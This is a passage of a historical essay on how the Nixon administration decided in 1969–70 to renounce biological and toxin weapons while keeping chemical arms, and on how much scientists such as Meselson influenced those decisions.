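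General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave Nixon the opposing case in November 1969, according to the minutes in Mauroni. He said the biological programme's main value was deterrence. If deterrence failed, the programme would give the country a modest ability to retaliate. Without that ability, the country would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons, and a nuclear response risked escalation. The programme was the only one in the non-communist world, and its agents and delivery systems cost just $7 million a year. The plant at Pine Bluff could begin production within 30 days, but once closed it would need two to three years to restart. The United States also could not verify what its enemies had. The Chiefs concluded that the country should keep its stockpile and the option to produce more.

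Wheeler supported his case for chemical deterrence by arguing that nobody had started using chemical weapons against a country that also had them, and he cited the Italian and Egyptian attacks. Japan's use of plague in China fits the same pattern. But the victims in these cases lacked any powerful means of retaliation, so their experience cannot show that a nuclear power needs to threaten germ attacks to deter them.

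The arsenal did cost little, but it was so small that it could hardly serve as the deterrent the Chiefs intended. The NSC staff pointed out that keeping a full capability would mean expanding the programme.

The long rebuilding time was a fair point, but weaker than it looked. When Richard Pedersen of the State Department asked whether converting commercial plants in wartime could shorten it, Vannoy agreed that it could, but thought that delivery systems would be as hard to develop as the agents. In any case, being ready within a month was useful only if it made sense to retaliate with biological weapons.

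Nobody disputed that the United States could not verify Soviet activities. Vannoy said that without on-site inspection it had "zero capability" to tell whether another country could produce biological weapons, and the CIA's representative agreed. But having its own biological weapons would not help the United States learn about Soviet ones. Vaccines, detectors and protective equipment would be useful whether or not the Soviet Union was cheating, and every agency wanted to continue defensive research. Vannoy argued that this required some offensive work too, since nobody could test a defence without something to test it against. The other agencies partly accepted this, which left the line between defensive and offensive research unclear.

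The worry about escalation is harder to dismiss. Mauroni, an Air Force specialist in weapons policy, calls the redundancy argument popular but insufficient. He asks whether a president who could not reply in kind to a germ attack on American troops would automatically go to nuclear war. Vannoy raised the related concern that a strict nuclear arms agreement might leave the United States facing a strong Soviet biological force that it could not match. In 1969, however, the United States also had powerful conventional forces and a chemical stockpile, and DuBridge preferred a chemical reply to a nuclear one. The objection would have been much stronger against giving up the chemical and biological programmes together. Wheeler told Nixon that the Chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones.

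### Useless or catastrophic?

Opponents of the programme argued that germ weapons had no clear military use, and also that they were so dangerous that the world had to be kept from acquiring them. The two claims seemed incompatible. The NSC staff made both almost side by side, writing that lethal agents had no clearly defined military utility and that a secret attack could kill large segments of the American population.

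Most of the contradiction disappears if battlefield and strategic uses are considered separately. Troops in combat can wear masks, and the NSC staff considered military defence easier against germs than against gas, which also requires cumbersome protective clothing. Commanders also need quick results, and people exposed to germs take several days to fall ill. City residents have no masks and may get no warning, and the delay does not protect them. The staff therefore classed lethal biological agents as strategic weapons, aimed purely at populations.

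Germ weapons had little strategic value for the United States because it could already destroy cities by other means. A government without nuclear weapons could reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts, as the cheap-weapon argument implies. Tucker notes in Issues in Science and Technology that secret American trials had shown the weapons could kill on a very large scale. He finds fear of such cheap weapons in hostile hands a more plausible motive for giving them up than the official complaint that they were unpredictable.

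If germ weapons were that unpredictable, the UN and WHO casualty estimates were doubtful too, and a cautious foreign government might have been as unimpressed by the weapons as the Pentagon's analysts were. But a weapon too unreliable for a general who needs to take a beach on a certain day could still serve someone who wants to terrorise a country and may not care exactly how many people die. The country under threat has to prepare for a successful attack, even though the weapon may fail.

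Arguing publicly for a ban also risked making germ weapons more attractive to other governments. Describing what the weapons could do to a city made the need for a ban obvious, but it also suggested them to any government looking for a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. Calling them useless might discourage other governments from building them, but it gave the public little reason to demand a ban.

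## How did Nixon's government decide to give them up?

President Johnson never acted on Hornig's proposal for a public promise, and Nixon might also have left the matter undecided if Laird had not asked for a study. The declassified papers that Wampler collected show that the White House quickly agreed to the request, which Laird sent to Kissinger in a one-page memo on 30 April 1969. Morton Halperin of Kissinger's staff backed an early study on 7 May, and two days later Kissinger told Laird that one would begin soon.

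### A slow summer

On 28 May, Kissinger issued a study order, *NSSM 59*, asking the agencies to examine the foreign threat, the possible uses of lethal and incapacitating agents, the reasons for testing and stockpiling, and the aims of research. He also asked them to review how the government distinguished lethal from non-lethal agents, including tear gas and defoliants. The agencies had to set out alternatives to existing policy, so abolition was at least open for discussion.

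The order came while Congress was pressing the Army over its plan to dump old poison gas in the Atlantic. Time's *The Dilemma of Chemical Warfare* reported that congressional investigators had moved on to the larger question of why a country with nuclear weapons needed chemical and biological ones.

The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, under Ronald Spiers of the State Department, ran the review. Three working groups studied the threat from other countries, the military uses of the weapons, and the diplomatic questions. The military part caused the most difficulty because the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep biological weapons and the civilians in Laird's office did not. The Pentagon produced two contradictory papers, and Laird withdrew one of them.

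According to the State Department's summaries, Laird told Warren Nutter, the assistant secretary in charge, that he wanted a say while the papers on the main issues were being drafted. He added by hand that he had requested the study himself and was "most interested in it". In September Halperin and Spiers both wrote to Kissinger about the Pentagon's delay, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October. By then the UN General Assembly was taking up the subject, and American delegates had only interim instructions. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that the delegates would be in considerable difficulty without a settled position.

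The Pentagon had halted production of biological agents in August, before anyone had presented the options to the president. The halt cannot have been complete, because Vannoy said in October that the Pine Bluff plant was spending about $5 million a year to produce agents for research.

### The Review Group

On 30 October Kissinger chaired a ninety-minute meeting of the Review Group, the committee of senior officials that prepared questions for the National Security Council (NSC). The council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show that he began by grouping the draft report's eleven issues under three headings: biological warfare, chemical warfare, and the Geneva Protocol together with tear gas and herbicides. The officials could then deal with biological weapons without first agreeing about chemical weapons.

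Kissinger saw three choices on biological weapons:

- keep a full capability, including lethal agents, for deterrence and retaliation, with the option of using them first
- keep only incapacitating agents
- keep only research, either for both offence and defence or for defence alone.

The Joint Chiefs wanted the full capability, as Vannoy confirmed, but nobody else did. Spiers said that the State Department had no formal position yet, but that its staff would advise Rogers to oppose the Chiefs. The State Department's copy of Kissinger's talking points shows that his staff had already expected general agreement on a purely defensive programme.

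Kissinger still questioned the case for first use. Spiers could imagine using germs almost as a strategic weapon, but thought the United States would also be using nuclear weapons by then. Kissinger asked why it would need both. Vannoy replied that it would depend on how much destruction the United States wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. When Kissinger asked whether an epidemic there might spread to Eastern Europe, Vannoy answered that the population could be prepared.

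The officials had more trouble separating defensive from offensive research. McRae suggested that a defensive programme could leave out the engineering needed for quick production, and Edward Proctor of the CIA said that such a programme would not prepare for mass production. Nutter agreed that some research was plainly offensive but found it hard to draw a line. The group sent the report back for seven changes, including a clarification of this distinction.

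The revised report of 10 November, which Mauroni reprints, gave working definitions of defensive and offensive research. Defensive research would concentrate on basic and exploratory studies, warning devices, treatment and prevention. Offensive research would concentrate on mass production and turning agents into weapons, and would include adopting new agents and weapons as standard. The report also stated that a defensive programme would inherently need some offensive work, but it gave no rule for how much.

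### Kissinger's paper and the meeting of 18 November

The report listed arguments for and against each option. On 17 November, Kissinger sent Nixon a separate paper, "Issues for Decision", which also included his recommendations. He told Nixon that he needed to read only this paper and his talking points. Kissinger had split the research option in two, making four options on biological weapons, and he noted that every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the fourth, research for defence alone. He recommended it, with "only enough offensive research and development to protect against technological surprise". He also recommended keeping lethal chemical weapons, including the stocks in Germany.

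The NSC met in the Cabinet Room the next afternoon for a little under two hours. Nixon opened by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant, one "about which we have little real knowledge". After the CIA's director, Richard Helms, briefed the group on the Soviet Union, Nixon said he hoped the government knew more about its own weapons than about Soviet ones.

General Wheeler then gave the Chiefs' case for keeping the biological stockpile and the ability to produce more. DuBridge questioned the value of retaliating with germs, and the group briefly discussed whether the British draft treaty would permit defensive research. Wheeler then backed away from his case, saying that the Chiefs cared less about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal research programme "pointed to defense", which was very close to Kissinger's fourth option. In the minutes, nobody argues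 for the germ arsenal after this, and Rogers remarked that there was not really much disagreement.

The minutes do not record why Wheeler retreated. He may have been saving his effort for the chemical arsenal, where the Chiefs had more to lose. If so, it worked fairly well. The Chiefs kept the lethal chemical stockpile, the stocks in Germany and the use of tear gas in Vietnam, though Nixon ruled out first use of incapacitating chemicals.

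### Nixon's reasons

Wampler points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs. The papers from 1969 are therefore the best evidence of why Nixon made it, and they support some motives much better than others.

The best-documented reason for the decision is the wish to protect chemical weapons. Laird told the NSC that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare, which he considered necessary for deterrence, and that the country was "on the verge of losing" its chemical capability. The evening before, he had told Kissinger by telephone that people could support biological research but nobody could support biological warfare. Nixon took up the argument at the meeting, saying that the government had mixed chemical and biological warfare together and should separate them. Elliot Richardson, Rogers's deputy, added that there was no significant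 international pressure to get rid of chemical stockpiles.

Tear gas mattered for a similar reason. Nixon was willing to send the Geneva Protocol back to the Senate, which would please critics at home and at the United Nations, but he did not want it to restrict the war in Vietnam. "We need tear gas and will use it," he said. State Department lawyers believed the Protocol prohibited most of that use. Kissinger had asked the Review Group whether the United States could make a reservation internally without announcing it, and everyone agreed it could not. Nixon decided to join without a formal reservation but publish an American understanding that the treaty did not cover tear gas. Other governments were likely to object, and giving up an entire class of weapons at the same time would make the administration look less grudging.

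Nixon also considered public opinion. In October DuBridge had urged Kissinger to give any renunciation wide publicity, to counter a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". At the NSC meeting Nixon asked for a positive statement that would show the right leadership while keeping national security in mind. He suggested moving some of the research to the health department, where the government could still get the information it needed. "That relaxes the scientists," he said. The day after the announcement he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved this, because he had lacked the confidence of the people and world leaders.

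Preliminary talks with the Soviet Union on limiting strategic nuclear weapons had opened in Helsinki on 17 November, and giving up germ weapons was an easy way to show that Nixon took arms control seriously. The evidence that this influenced the decision is mostly the timing. The talks come up only once in the minutes, when Nixon compares ways of briefing Congress. Kissinger's paper also reported an opposing concern, that if the United States supported a ban on germ weapons that nobody could verify, it might find it harder to resist unverifiable terms in other agreements.

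There is even less evidence that the government wanted to discourage imitators, although this had been central to Meselson's case. On 30 October Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and all agreed that they could. Nixon said publicly that he hoped "the examples we set today" would contribute to peace and understanding. But neither the biological part of Kissinger's paper nor the minutes of 18 November gives the spread of biological weapons as a reason for abandoning them. Nixon may well have had it in mind, but it is hard to show that it influenced him as much as the political advantages did.

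### The announcement and the secret order

Nixon wanted to announce the decision on a Sunday, in time for the Monday papers, but he announced it on Tuesday 25 November, after a White House breakfast for members of Congress. (Wampler places the announcement at Fort Detrick, which seems to be a mistake.) On the same day Kissinger signed a secret order, National Security Decision Memorandum 35 (NSDM 35). Under both Nixon's written statement and NSDM 35, the United States would renounce biological warfare and dispose of its stocks, but the two documents differ on several other points.

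| | Public statement | NSDM 35 |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological research** | Defensive measures only, such as immunization and safety | Research for defence, including work on offensive aspects needed to decide what defences to develop |
| **Chemical weapons** | No first use of lethal or incapacitating agents | The same, but with an arsenal to deter attack and retaliate |
| **Tear gas and herbicides** | Not mentioned | Exempt from the promise of no first use |
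| **Geneva Protocol** | Goes to the Senate | Goes to the Senate with a statement that it does not cover tear gas or herbicides in war |

Every agency had accepted that some offensive research was necessary, and the order included a clause allowing it. This exception was missing from the public statement, and the order set no clear limit on how much offensive work was allowed. Wampler lists the room left for offensive studies among the reasons why people in the Soviet Union suspected that the American programme had never ended.

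The National Security Council's order required the CIA to keep watching other countries' biological programmes and a committee of under secretaries to review the American one every year. Neither measure gave foreigners a way to check what the United States was doing.

### The chemical arsenal stayed

Nixon kept the American chemical weapons programme when he ended the biological one. NSDM 35 made the chemical programme's official purpose to deter chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. It also allowed the Army to keep its chemical stocks overseas, except on Okinawa. People often write that Nixon ended both programmes, and Wampler makes this mistake in introducing the documents.

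The public statement may have encouraged the confusion, because it listed the uses of chemical weapons that Nixon had ruled out without stating that he was keeping the weapons. Reporters at the time understood the difference, and Time's *Banning the Germs* reported that the United States would still use its lethal chemical weapons in response to a similar attack. The article was less accurate in presenting the decision as a rebuff to the Pentagon. Nixon did reject the Joint Chiefs' original position, but his defence secretary had recommended the renunciation.

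Officials went on planning for chemical war. Nixon learned from the cover memo to the NSC Under Secretaries Committee's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971) that the committee had asked for a Pentagon-led study of what an adequate deterrent and retaliatory capability would be. Kissinger had asked the Review Group the same question more than a year earlier without getting a satisfactory answer.

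Laird's plan to protect the chemical programme only partly succeeded. Congress continued to legislate on chemical and biological weapons together. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group recorded that by October 1970 Congress's restrictions also covered buying and disposing of lethal chemical agents and all biological ones. Mauroni thinks that treating the two together seriously hampered efforts to modernise the chemical arsenal. President Reagan later persuaded Congress to pay for new chemical weapons, and George H. W. Bush cancelled the offensive chemical programme. The State Department's historians note that the Senate had still not approved the Geneva Protocol when Nixon's first term ended.

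### Destroying the stocks

NSDM 35 only required Laird to recommend how to dispose of the biological weapons and set no date for destroying them. The anthrax was still on the Army's inventory in July 1970. By then Nixon had also renounced toxins, which his November statement had not mentioned. The Army destroyed most of the arsenal in 1971 and 1972. Tucker writes in Issues in Science and Technology that destroying the entire stockpile took three years.

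The CIA had its own small collection. Since 1952 a division at Fort Detrick had worked on agents and toxins for the agency and held a supply for its possible use. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for this work, and they kept few records. An officer from outside the project reported it in April 1975, after the agency's director had repeatedly told employees to disclose questionable past activities. Searchers then went through the agency's laboratory storage and on 20 May found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used storeroom.

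In *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence*, Colby (1975) told a Senate committee that a retired branch chief had admitted moving the shellfish toxin out of Fort Detrick. The man said that the toxin had been so costly and difficult to isolate that destroying it made no sense. He and the project officer both said they had not told their superiors. The quantity was tiny by military standards, but Edward Schantz, who had worked on toxins for the Army, told the Church Committee that it was about a third of all the shellfish toxin ever produced.

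Witnesses disagreed about who had known of the president's order. Helms and his deputy for operations remembered giving clear instructions for the Army to destroy the CIA's stock. Nathan Gordon, who had run the chemistry branch, testified to the Church Committee that nobody had given him such instructions. He also said he had accepted 5 grams of the toxin, less than half of what the searchers found. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reported evidence that middle-level officials had deliberately ignored Nixon. Secrecy may also have contributed. A lawyer for the committee recalled Helms saying that NSDM 35 was too secret to show to lower-level employees, even those who worked on biological warfare. Schantz, at the Defense Department, had seen essentially the same instructions spelled out and had no doubt that they covered shellfish toxin.

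Wampler gives a much more alarming list of what the CIA kept, including 100 grams of anthrax, smallpox and several other agents. This looks like the supply Fort Detrick held for the agency before the order. Colby testified that, according to Defense Department records, the Army had destroyed all of it in 1970 except the shellfish toxin and the venom. He admitted he had no separate accounting for each agent, so his version is probable but not certain.

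Senator Frank Church opened the hearings, published as the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), by saying that the CIA had kept the toxins for five years in defiance of both the president and a solemn international commitment. The CIA had defied the president's order, but the BWC had been in force for only about two months when the searchers opened the storeroom. Colby said the toxins were kept because the agency had suitable controls but did not apply them.

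## How much did scientific advice change the decisions?

In February 1970, Nixon made a second decision, which covered the toxins in the CIA's storeroom. It is the best test of how much scientists mattered, because the question was narrow, the agencies put their preferences in writing, and Nixon chose an option that neither his science adviser nor his defence secretary had recommended. About three weeks earlier, Meselson had sent Kissinger a paper arguing for that option. The introduction to Statecraft's interview with Meselson credits the decision to "one man".

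### The gap in the November announcement

While the government treated chemical and biological warfare as one subject, it made little practical difference whether toxins counted as chemical or biological weapons. In November 1969 Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones, without mentioning toxins. The Army could now go on making toxins if they counted as chemical weapons, but had to stop if they counted as biological.

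The omission of toxins looks more like an oversight than a plan. Mauroni mentions a meeting transcript in which a Navy captain from the State Department had to explain to Kissinger what a toxin was and how it differed from a nerve agent. The New York Times soon reported that the agencies disagreed over how to classify toxins, and the State Department lists a Pentagon paper about the story. Members of Congress also commented on the omission, according to Wright.

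Officials first tried to settle how to treat toxins by classifying them. On 18 December Michael Guhin of the NSC staff advised Kissinger to class toxins as chemicals and to judge them by their usefulness as chemical weapons. According to Wampler's summary of the memo, the stockpile consisted of 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of the incapacitating staphylococcal toxin, and the Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitant deserved more research. Four days later DuBridge, the science adviser, agreed with Guhin's classification because toxins, unlike biological agents, cannot reproduce. The UN experts had also counted toxins as chemicals.

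The definition of toxins as chemicals was biologically sound, but it made policy awkward because the United States could obtain toxins only from the organisms that produced them. A "chemical" toxin programme would therefore have kept a germ production plant running at Pine Bluff. On 31 December, Kissinger ordered a full review in *National Security Study Memorandum 85* and gave the agencies until 16 January to report.

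### Three options

The agencies were still revising the report on 4 February. It offered the following choices.

| | What the United States would do | Who backed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Option I** | Keep the right to develop and stockpile toxins, however produced | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| **Option II** | Give up toxins made from living organisms, but keep the right to those made by chemical synthesis | Laird's office, DuBridge and, by Meselson's account, Kissinger |
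| **Option III** | Give up all toxin weapons and keep only defensive research | ACDA and, by Meselson's account, the State Department |

Option II would have allowed the United States to produce toxins chemically, but David Packard, Laird's deputy, acknowledged on 12 February that it could not yet do so. Laird's office wanted research to find out how. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep both chemical and biological production open.

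DuBridge (1970), in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser (DuBridge)*, gave mostly political reasons for the middle option. He thought it would satisfy most of the president's critics because the military would no longer need biological production at Pine Bluff. In his view, a complete ban would restrict the Pentagon further and do little more to satisfy the critics. He also worried that banning synthetic toxins might blur the line between permitted and forbidden chemicals.

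Gerard Smith, the director of ACDA, weighed the same considerations and supported a complete ban. Smith (1970), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, found the case for retaliating with toxins unpersuasive and the political harm far too great. He argued that keeping the option would damage the credibility of the November announcement and make it harder to win support for the British draft treaty or to ratify the Geneva Protocol. It might also interest other countries in toxins. The US Information Agency, which handled American publicity abroad, similarly warned about the president's credibility.

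### "What Policy for Toxins?"

Meselson sent his paper, *What Policy for Toxins?* (Meselson, 1970), to Kissinger on 20 January, revised it two days later, and circulated it to several other people working on the problem. He noted that some texts classed toxins as chemical and others as biological, and advised the government not to base its policy on the definition. He argued that the policy should instead follow from three aims: military needs, arms control, and the president's authority and credibility.

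He argued that toxins would add almost nothing militarily to the nerve agents the country already had. Nerve agents act faster and force enemy troops to wear heavy protective suits, while a mask is enough against toxins. He conceded that further development might remove some of the toxins' drawbacks, but thought the advantage would be modest. A good incapacitating toxin was also conceivable, but the United States had no great need for one because it had already promised not to use incapacitants first.

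In his arms control section, he applied the cheap-weapon argument to toxins. No country seemed to have a working toxin weapon or to be making a serious effort to get one, and the United States stood to lose if poorer countries got one. He also argued that an active toxin programme would prevent the Army from opening up Fort Detrick and demilitarising Pine Bluff. Foreigners would still see secret laboratories and a plant able to make germ weapons, and could tell their governments that the Americans had not really stopped.

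In the last section, Meselson warned that Nixon would lose the credit he had won in November if he pursued a toxin programme, even among people who usually supported him. He quoted a Washington Post editorial of 9 January, which said of Nixon, "He can scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism." The editorial argued that the public objected to using disease as a weapon, whether bacteria or their toxins caused it.

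### Did one passage settle it?

By Meselson's account, Nixon and Kissinger were at Key Biscayne, the president's retreat in Florida, with a paper that set out the three options and recommended the middle one. Meselson never asked Kissinger why he favoured that option, but guessed that he did not want to fight Laird over toxins when he needed him on other matters. That evening Kissinger telephoned their mutual friend Paul Doty because he could not find Meselson's paper. He called again at about half past ten or eleven to say that it had turned up and that Nixon had chosen the complete ban. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on credibility had mattered to the president, and that nobody cared about toxins anyway.

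Some of this fits the record. The White House announced the decision on 14 February, and the order signed on 20 February renounced toxins made by either method. Meselson also says that Kissinger's copy of his paper carries an assistant's markings, so someone on the staff read it closely. Nixon's schedule for the day, which the Statecraft interviewer found, shows him talking to Kissinger for about eight minutes in the early evening before going to see a film. The only evidence of what Nixon read, or why he chose as he did, is Meselson's memory of what Kissinger told him, and Kissinger had some reason to flatter a friend.

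Meselson also remembers the editorial as more pointed than it was. He recalls a line about how the president could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism, but Nixon had not renounced nerve gas, and the sentence Meselson quoted in 1970 was about typhoid. He also now says that the British wanted to keep toxins by calling them chemical weapons, although in 1970 he wrote that Britain was willing to extend its draft treaty to cover them. These slips are a reason not to rely on the details of his story, though they do not discredit all of it.

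A larger difficulty is that Nixon could have heard the credibility argument from several other people. Smith made it in an official memorandum to Kissinger, and the Post had published it before Meselson wrote his paper. But Smith or his staff may have read Meselson's paper, which was circulating by late January. Smith's memo has two of the same themes, credibility and the risk of arousing foreign interest. Meselson also had friends in that part of the government. One of them, on the American delegation to the disarmament talks in Geneva, wrote on 20 February to thank him for telephoning "last Saturday", the day of the announcement. In the same letter, now among Meselson's papers, the friend enclosed Kissinger's press briefing on toxins and called it "replete with misinformation".

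Meselson's paper probably helped by putting a good argument in front of the right person at the right time, but he cannot have been the only cause. The public version came too late to affect the decision. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates the paper's reprinting in the Congressional Record to 18 February, four days after the announcement.

The toxin case also suggests that scientific advisers could agree on the science and still recommend different policies. DuBridge, the president's science adviser, and Meselson, an outside biologist, favored different options, though they did not disagree about any fact of biology. DuBridge's definition of a biological agent would by itself have left toxins in the same category as nerve gases. Meselson prevailed by setting that definition aside and, if Kissinger's remark is accurate, by using a political argument he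 took from a journalist. Meselson told Statecraft that he would not normally have included a section on politics, because he thought of himself as a scientific and military adviser.

The choice between Options II and III made little difference in the short term. Both would have ended the only kind of toxin production the United States could manage, and both would have let the Army give up Pine Bluff. By July 1970 Laird planned to hand the plant and the Fort Detrick laboratories to the health department. The complete ban mattered more in the long term because it removed the incentive to learn how to synthesise toxins for weapons. It also avoided an unworkable rule, since nobody could have told from a toxin used on a battlefield who had made it or how. The 1972 convention covers toxins whatever their origin or method of production, and the United States would have found that hard to accept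 under Option II.

### Four explanations for the renunciation

Historians have had to explain the larger decision of November 1969 without any account from Nixon or Kissinger. In a chapter published in 1990, before most of the White House papers were released, Wright concludes that Nixon's precise reasons "remain obscure". Those papers have since made it easier to compare four explanations: persuasion by scientists, Laird's handling of the Pentagon, the armed forces' weak attachment to the weapons, and domestic politics.

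The main evidence that scientists influenced the decisions is how closely the policy matched their advice. PSAC recommended ending the offensive programme and destroying the stocks, and Nixon did both. Wright thinks biologists' worries about future military uses of their science possibly played a part, but suggests that the strategists' argument about keeping war expensive may have been decisive. Wampler calls Meselson a key critic who supplied Kissinger with studies, but adds that thinking inside the administration was moving the same way. Wampler relies partly on Jeanne Guillemin, a Boston College sociologist and leading historian of biological weapons who was married to Meselson. The marriage gave her unusual access to one participant, but it also means that her account and his should not be counted as independent evidence.

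Meselson gave a fairly modest explanation, telling John Rezek of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Nixon had "little hesitation" once the matter reached him. He said the government's review showed that the United States had more reliable weapons for every major military need, and that a germ programme would undercut any effort to stop others from acquiring one. The first reason is prominent in the papers that went to Nixon. The second, Meselson's favourite, is much harder to find in Kissinger's recommendations.

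There is a strong case that Laird made the November decision possible. He asked for the review, withdrew one of the Pentagon's two conflicting papers, and backed a programme limited to defensive research. On 17 November Ronald Spiers advised the secretary of state to support Laird's position, so the main civilian departments agreed with Laird before the council met. A president can more easily overrule the Joint Chiefs when their civilian superior disagrees with them. But this does not explain the toxin decision, in which Laird's office preferred Option II and was overruled.

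The military's weak attachment to germ weapons helps explain both decisions. David Goldman's *The Generals and the Germs* (2009) examines how the Army's leaders responded to Nixon's review. Officers who really want a weapon can usually delay its abolition for years, but General Wheeler gave up the biological stockpile within a single meeting. Meselson recalls that Fort Detrick struggled to persuade any of the armed services to buy what it developed, because commanders could not tell how large an attack they would need. The Army did have several agents in its arsenal, so he goes too far in doubting that it ever adopted a biological weapon as standard.

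The programme was working, at least in trials, when Nixon ended it. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, write that the United States had acquired an advanced capability by the late 1960s. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Tucker writes that the effort had by then "finally reached fruition" after 25 years. But the generals giving it up seem to have had no plan they cared about for using it.

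Domestic politics explains the timing best. Wright reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted in 1969 to cut all $16 million for research on offensive chemical and biological weapons. In August the Senate added amendments that restricted open-air tests and the purchase of delivery systems, and required the Pentagon to report on its spending twice a year. Nixon could wait for Congress to dismantle the programme, or end it himself and take the credit. He faced the same pressure in February 1970, when the lack of a clear policy on toxins threatened to spoil a popular announcement.

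These explanations overlap, which somewhat strengthens the case that the scientists had influence. Members of Congress and journalists had learned about the weapons partly from Meselson and his colleagues, so the scientists were indirectly responsible for some of the political pressure. But the accidents at Skull Valley and on Okinawa, which alarmed people most, had nothing to do with them.

### Without the advisers

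The Johnson years offer a rough comparison. In 1966 and 1967 PSAC, Hornig and 5,000 petitioners asked only for a promise not to use biological weapons first, much less than Nixon later gave, but the Joint Chiefs blocked it. Many of the same scientists succeeded under Nixon with much the same arguments. The difference was that chemical and biological weapons had become an embarrassment, and the new defence secretary wanted to give up the biological ones in order to keep the chemical ones.

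The American biological arsenal would therefore probably have shrunk or disappeared during the 1970s even without Meselson and PSAC. Congress was cutting its funding, the Pentagon had already halted production, and the Office of Systems Analysis had based its view on what the forces needed.

Scientific advice probably made the most difference to the form of the renunciation, though this can't be tested. Without it, officials might have settled for an idle plant and a small reserve of incapacitants, which was one of the options on Kissinger's list. They could have said little about it and reversed it later. The scientists pushed for a complete and public break. PSAC wanted no stocks at all. DuBridge wanted wide publicity, and in December asked for the destruction of the weapons to be publicised so that the world would keep believing in the policy. Meselson wanted the laboratories opened and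 toxins included. A quiet reduction would have saved the same money, but other governments would have had less reason to follow the example.

### Tear gas, herbicides and nerve gas

The same scientists, with the same friends in the White House, also wanted the government to stop using tear gas and herbicides in war. Most countries agreed with them. Wright notes that only Australia and Portugal joined the United States in voting against a UN resolution, introduced by Sweden in November 1969, stating that the Geneva Protocol covered both. In December DuBridge urged Kissinger to find a policy that would answer the critics, but Nixon kept the exemption for tear gas and herbicides. In July 1970 Kissinger advised him to tell the Senate how the administration interpreted the Protocol but to leave that interpretation out of the formal ratification, so that other countries would have less to object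 to.

The government gave up herbicides first, and did so gradually. Meselson led a field study of their effects in Vietnam in 1970 for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. By February 1971 the NSC Under Secretaries Committee had agreed to end crop spraying, and a ban on Agent Orange was already in force. The 1967 petition had asked Johnson to stop destroying crops, so this was a success, though it came four years late. In *The Geneva Protocol* (1971), a State Department memorandum to Nixon, Secretary of State William Rogers went further and recommended an immediate end to all herbicide operations in Vietnam, arguing that this would help win the Senate's consent to the protocol.

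The dispute over tear gas took longer to settle. In 1971 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, still under Fulbright, asked Nixon to reconsider his interpretation of the Protocol. A later government paper, since published by the State Department, predicted that the Senate would probably not approve the Protocol until the administration changed its position. The Pentagon refused to give up first use. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* warned President Ford that the deadlock was also delaying the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union and Britain were ready to ratify. Ford gave way in late 1974, and *National Security Decision Memorandum 279* recorded that he was prepared to renounce the first use of both tear gas and herbicides in war, except in certain circumstances. The United States joined the Protocol in 1975, fifty years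 after proposing its ban on gas.

By then American troops had left Vietnam, so the concession required the armed forces to give up much less than it would have in 1969. The scientists' argument had hardly changed. Their most useful ally was a Senate committee that Meselson had briefed in closed session years earlier and that could refuse its consent.

Chemical disarmament took longest. According to Wright, the United States made no chemical weapons between 1969 and December 1987, but it kept its stockpile. Formal talks with the Soviet Union on a treaty began only in 1976. The president's scientists did not always press for disarmament. According to the State Department, Edward David, who succeeded DuBridge as science adviser, supported an option that neither banned production nor limited stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, and the United States destroyed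 the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. The chemical industry had fought the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, but it supported the Convention. Meselson remembers Monsanto and DuPont releasing staff to help with the negotiations.

Across these cases, the scientists' success varied much less with the quality of their advice than with how much the armed forces stood to lose. They won quickly on germ weapons and toxins, which no commander was using. They lost on tear gas, which soldiers were firing every week, and on nerve gas, which the Joint Chiefs thought they needed to deter the Soviet Union. The cases were not independent, which weakens the comparison. Laird gave up germ weapons partly to protect gas, so the scientists' success on one was tied to their defeat on the other.

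### An epistemic community?

Political scientists call a group of experts who influence governments in this way an "epistemic community". Peter Haas, who popularised the term in 1992, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share certain values, agree on what causes what, apply the same standards of evidence and pursue a common policy. He expected such groups to matter most when leaders face a technical problem they do not understand, because leaders then turn to experts for help in working out where their interests lie.

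Part of Haas's theory fits this case well. Nixon admitted to the National Security Council that the government knew little about the subject, and Kissinger had to ask what a toxin was. Meselson, Doty and their friends all believed that disease should not be a weapon, and they shared a theory of why cheap weapons would harm the United States. Their clearances, consultancies and committee seats gave them the foothold inside government that Haas's theory requires.

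It is harder to find a policy that the scientists shared. The 1967 petitioners rejected any lasting distinction between chemical and biological warfare, while Lederberg wanted to deal with biological weapons separately. DuBridge and Meselson disagreed about toxins. The microbiologists with the most direct expertise had worked for Fort Detrick or advised it, and many of them saw nothing wrong with the programme. They would have had the better claim to be heard if only expertise had mattered.

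Haas's idea describes Meselson's circle better than it describes biologists in general, but even for them it leaves out the role of friendship. Meselson told Rezek that scientists' influence on major decisions depends greatly on how particular scientists get on with a particular president or senior cabinet official. He advises anyone who wants to stop the spread of other weapons to go to the top, but he told Statecraft he was not sure he could have done so without knowing Kissinger.

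## Why was the 1972 convention written without inspections?

Nixon's renunciation bound only the United States, and a later president could have reversed it. A treaty would bind other governments and be harder to undo. Britain had proposed one before Nixon took office, and by July 1969 had concluded that inspections would not work.

### The British draft

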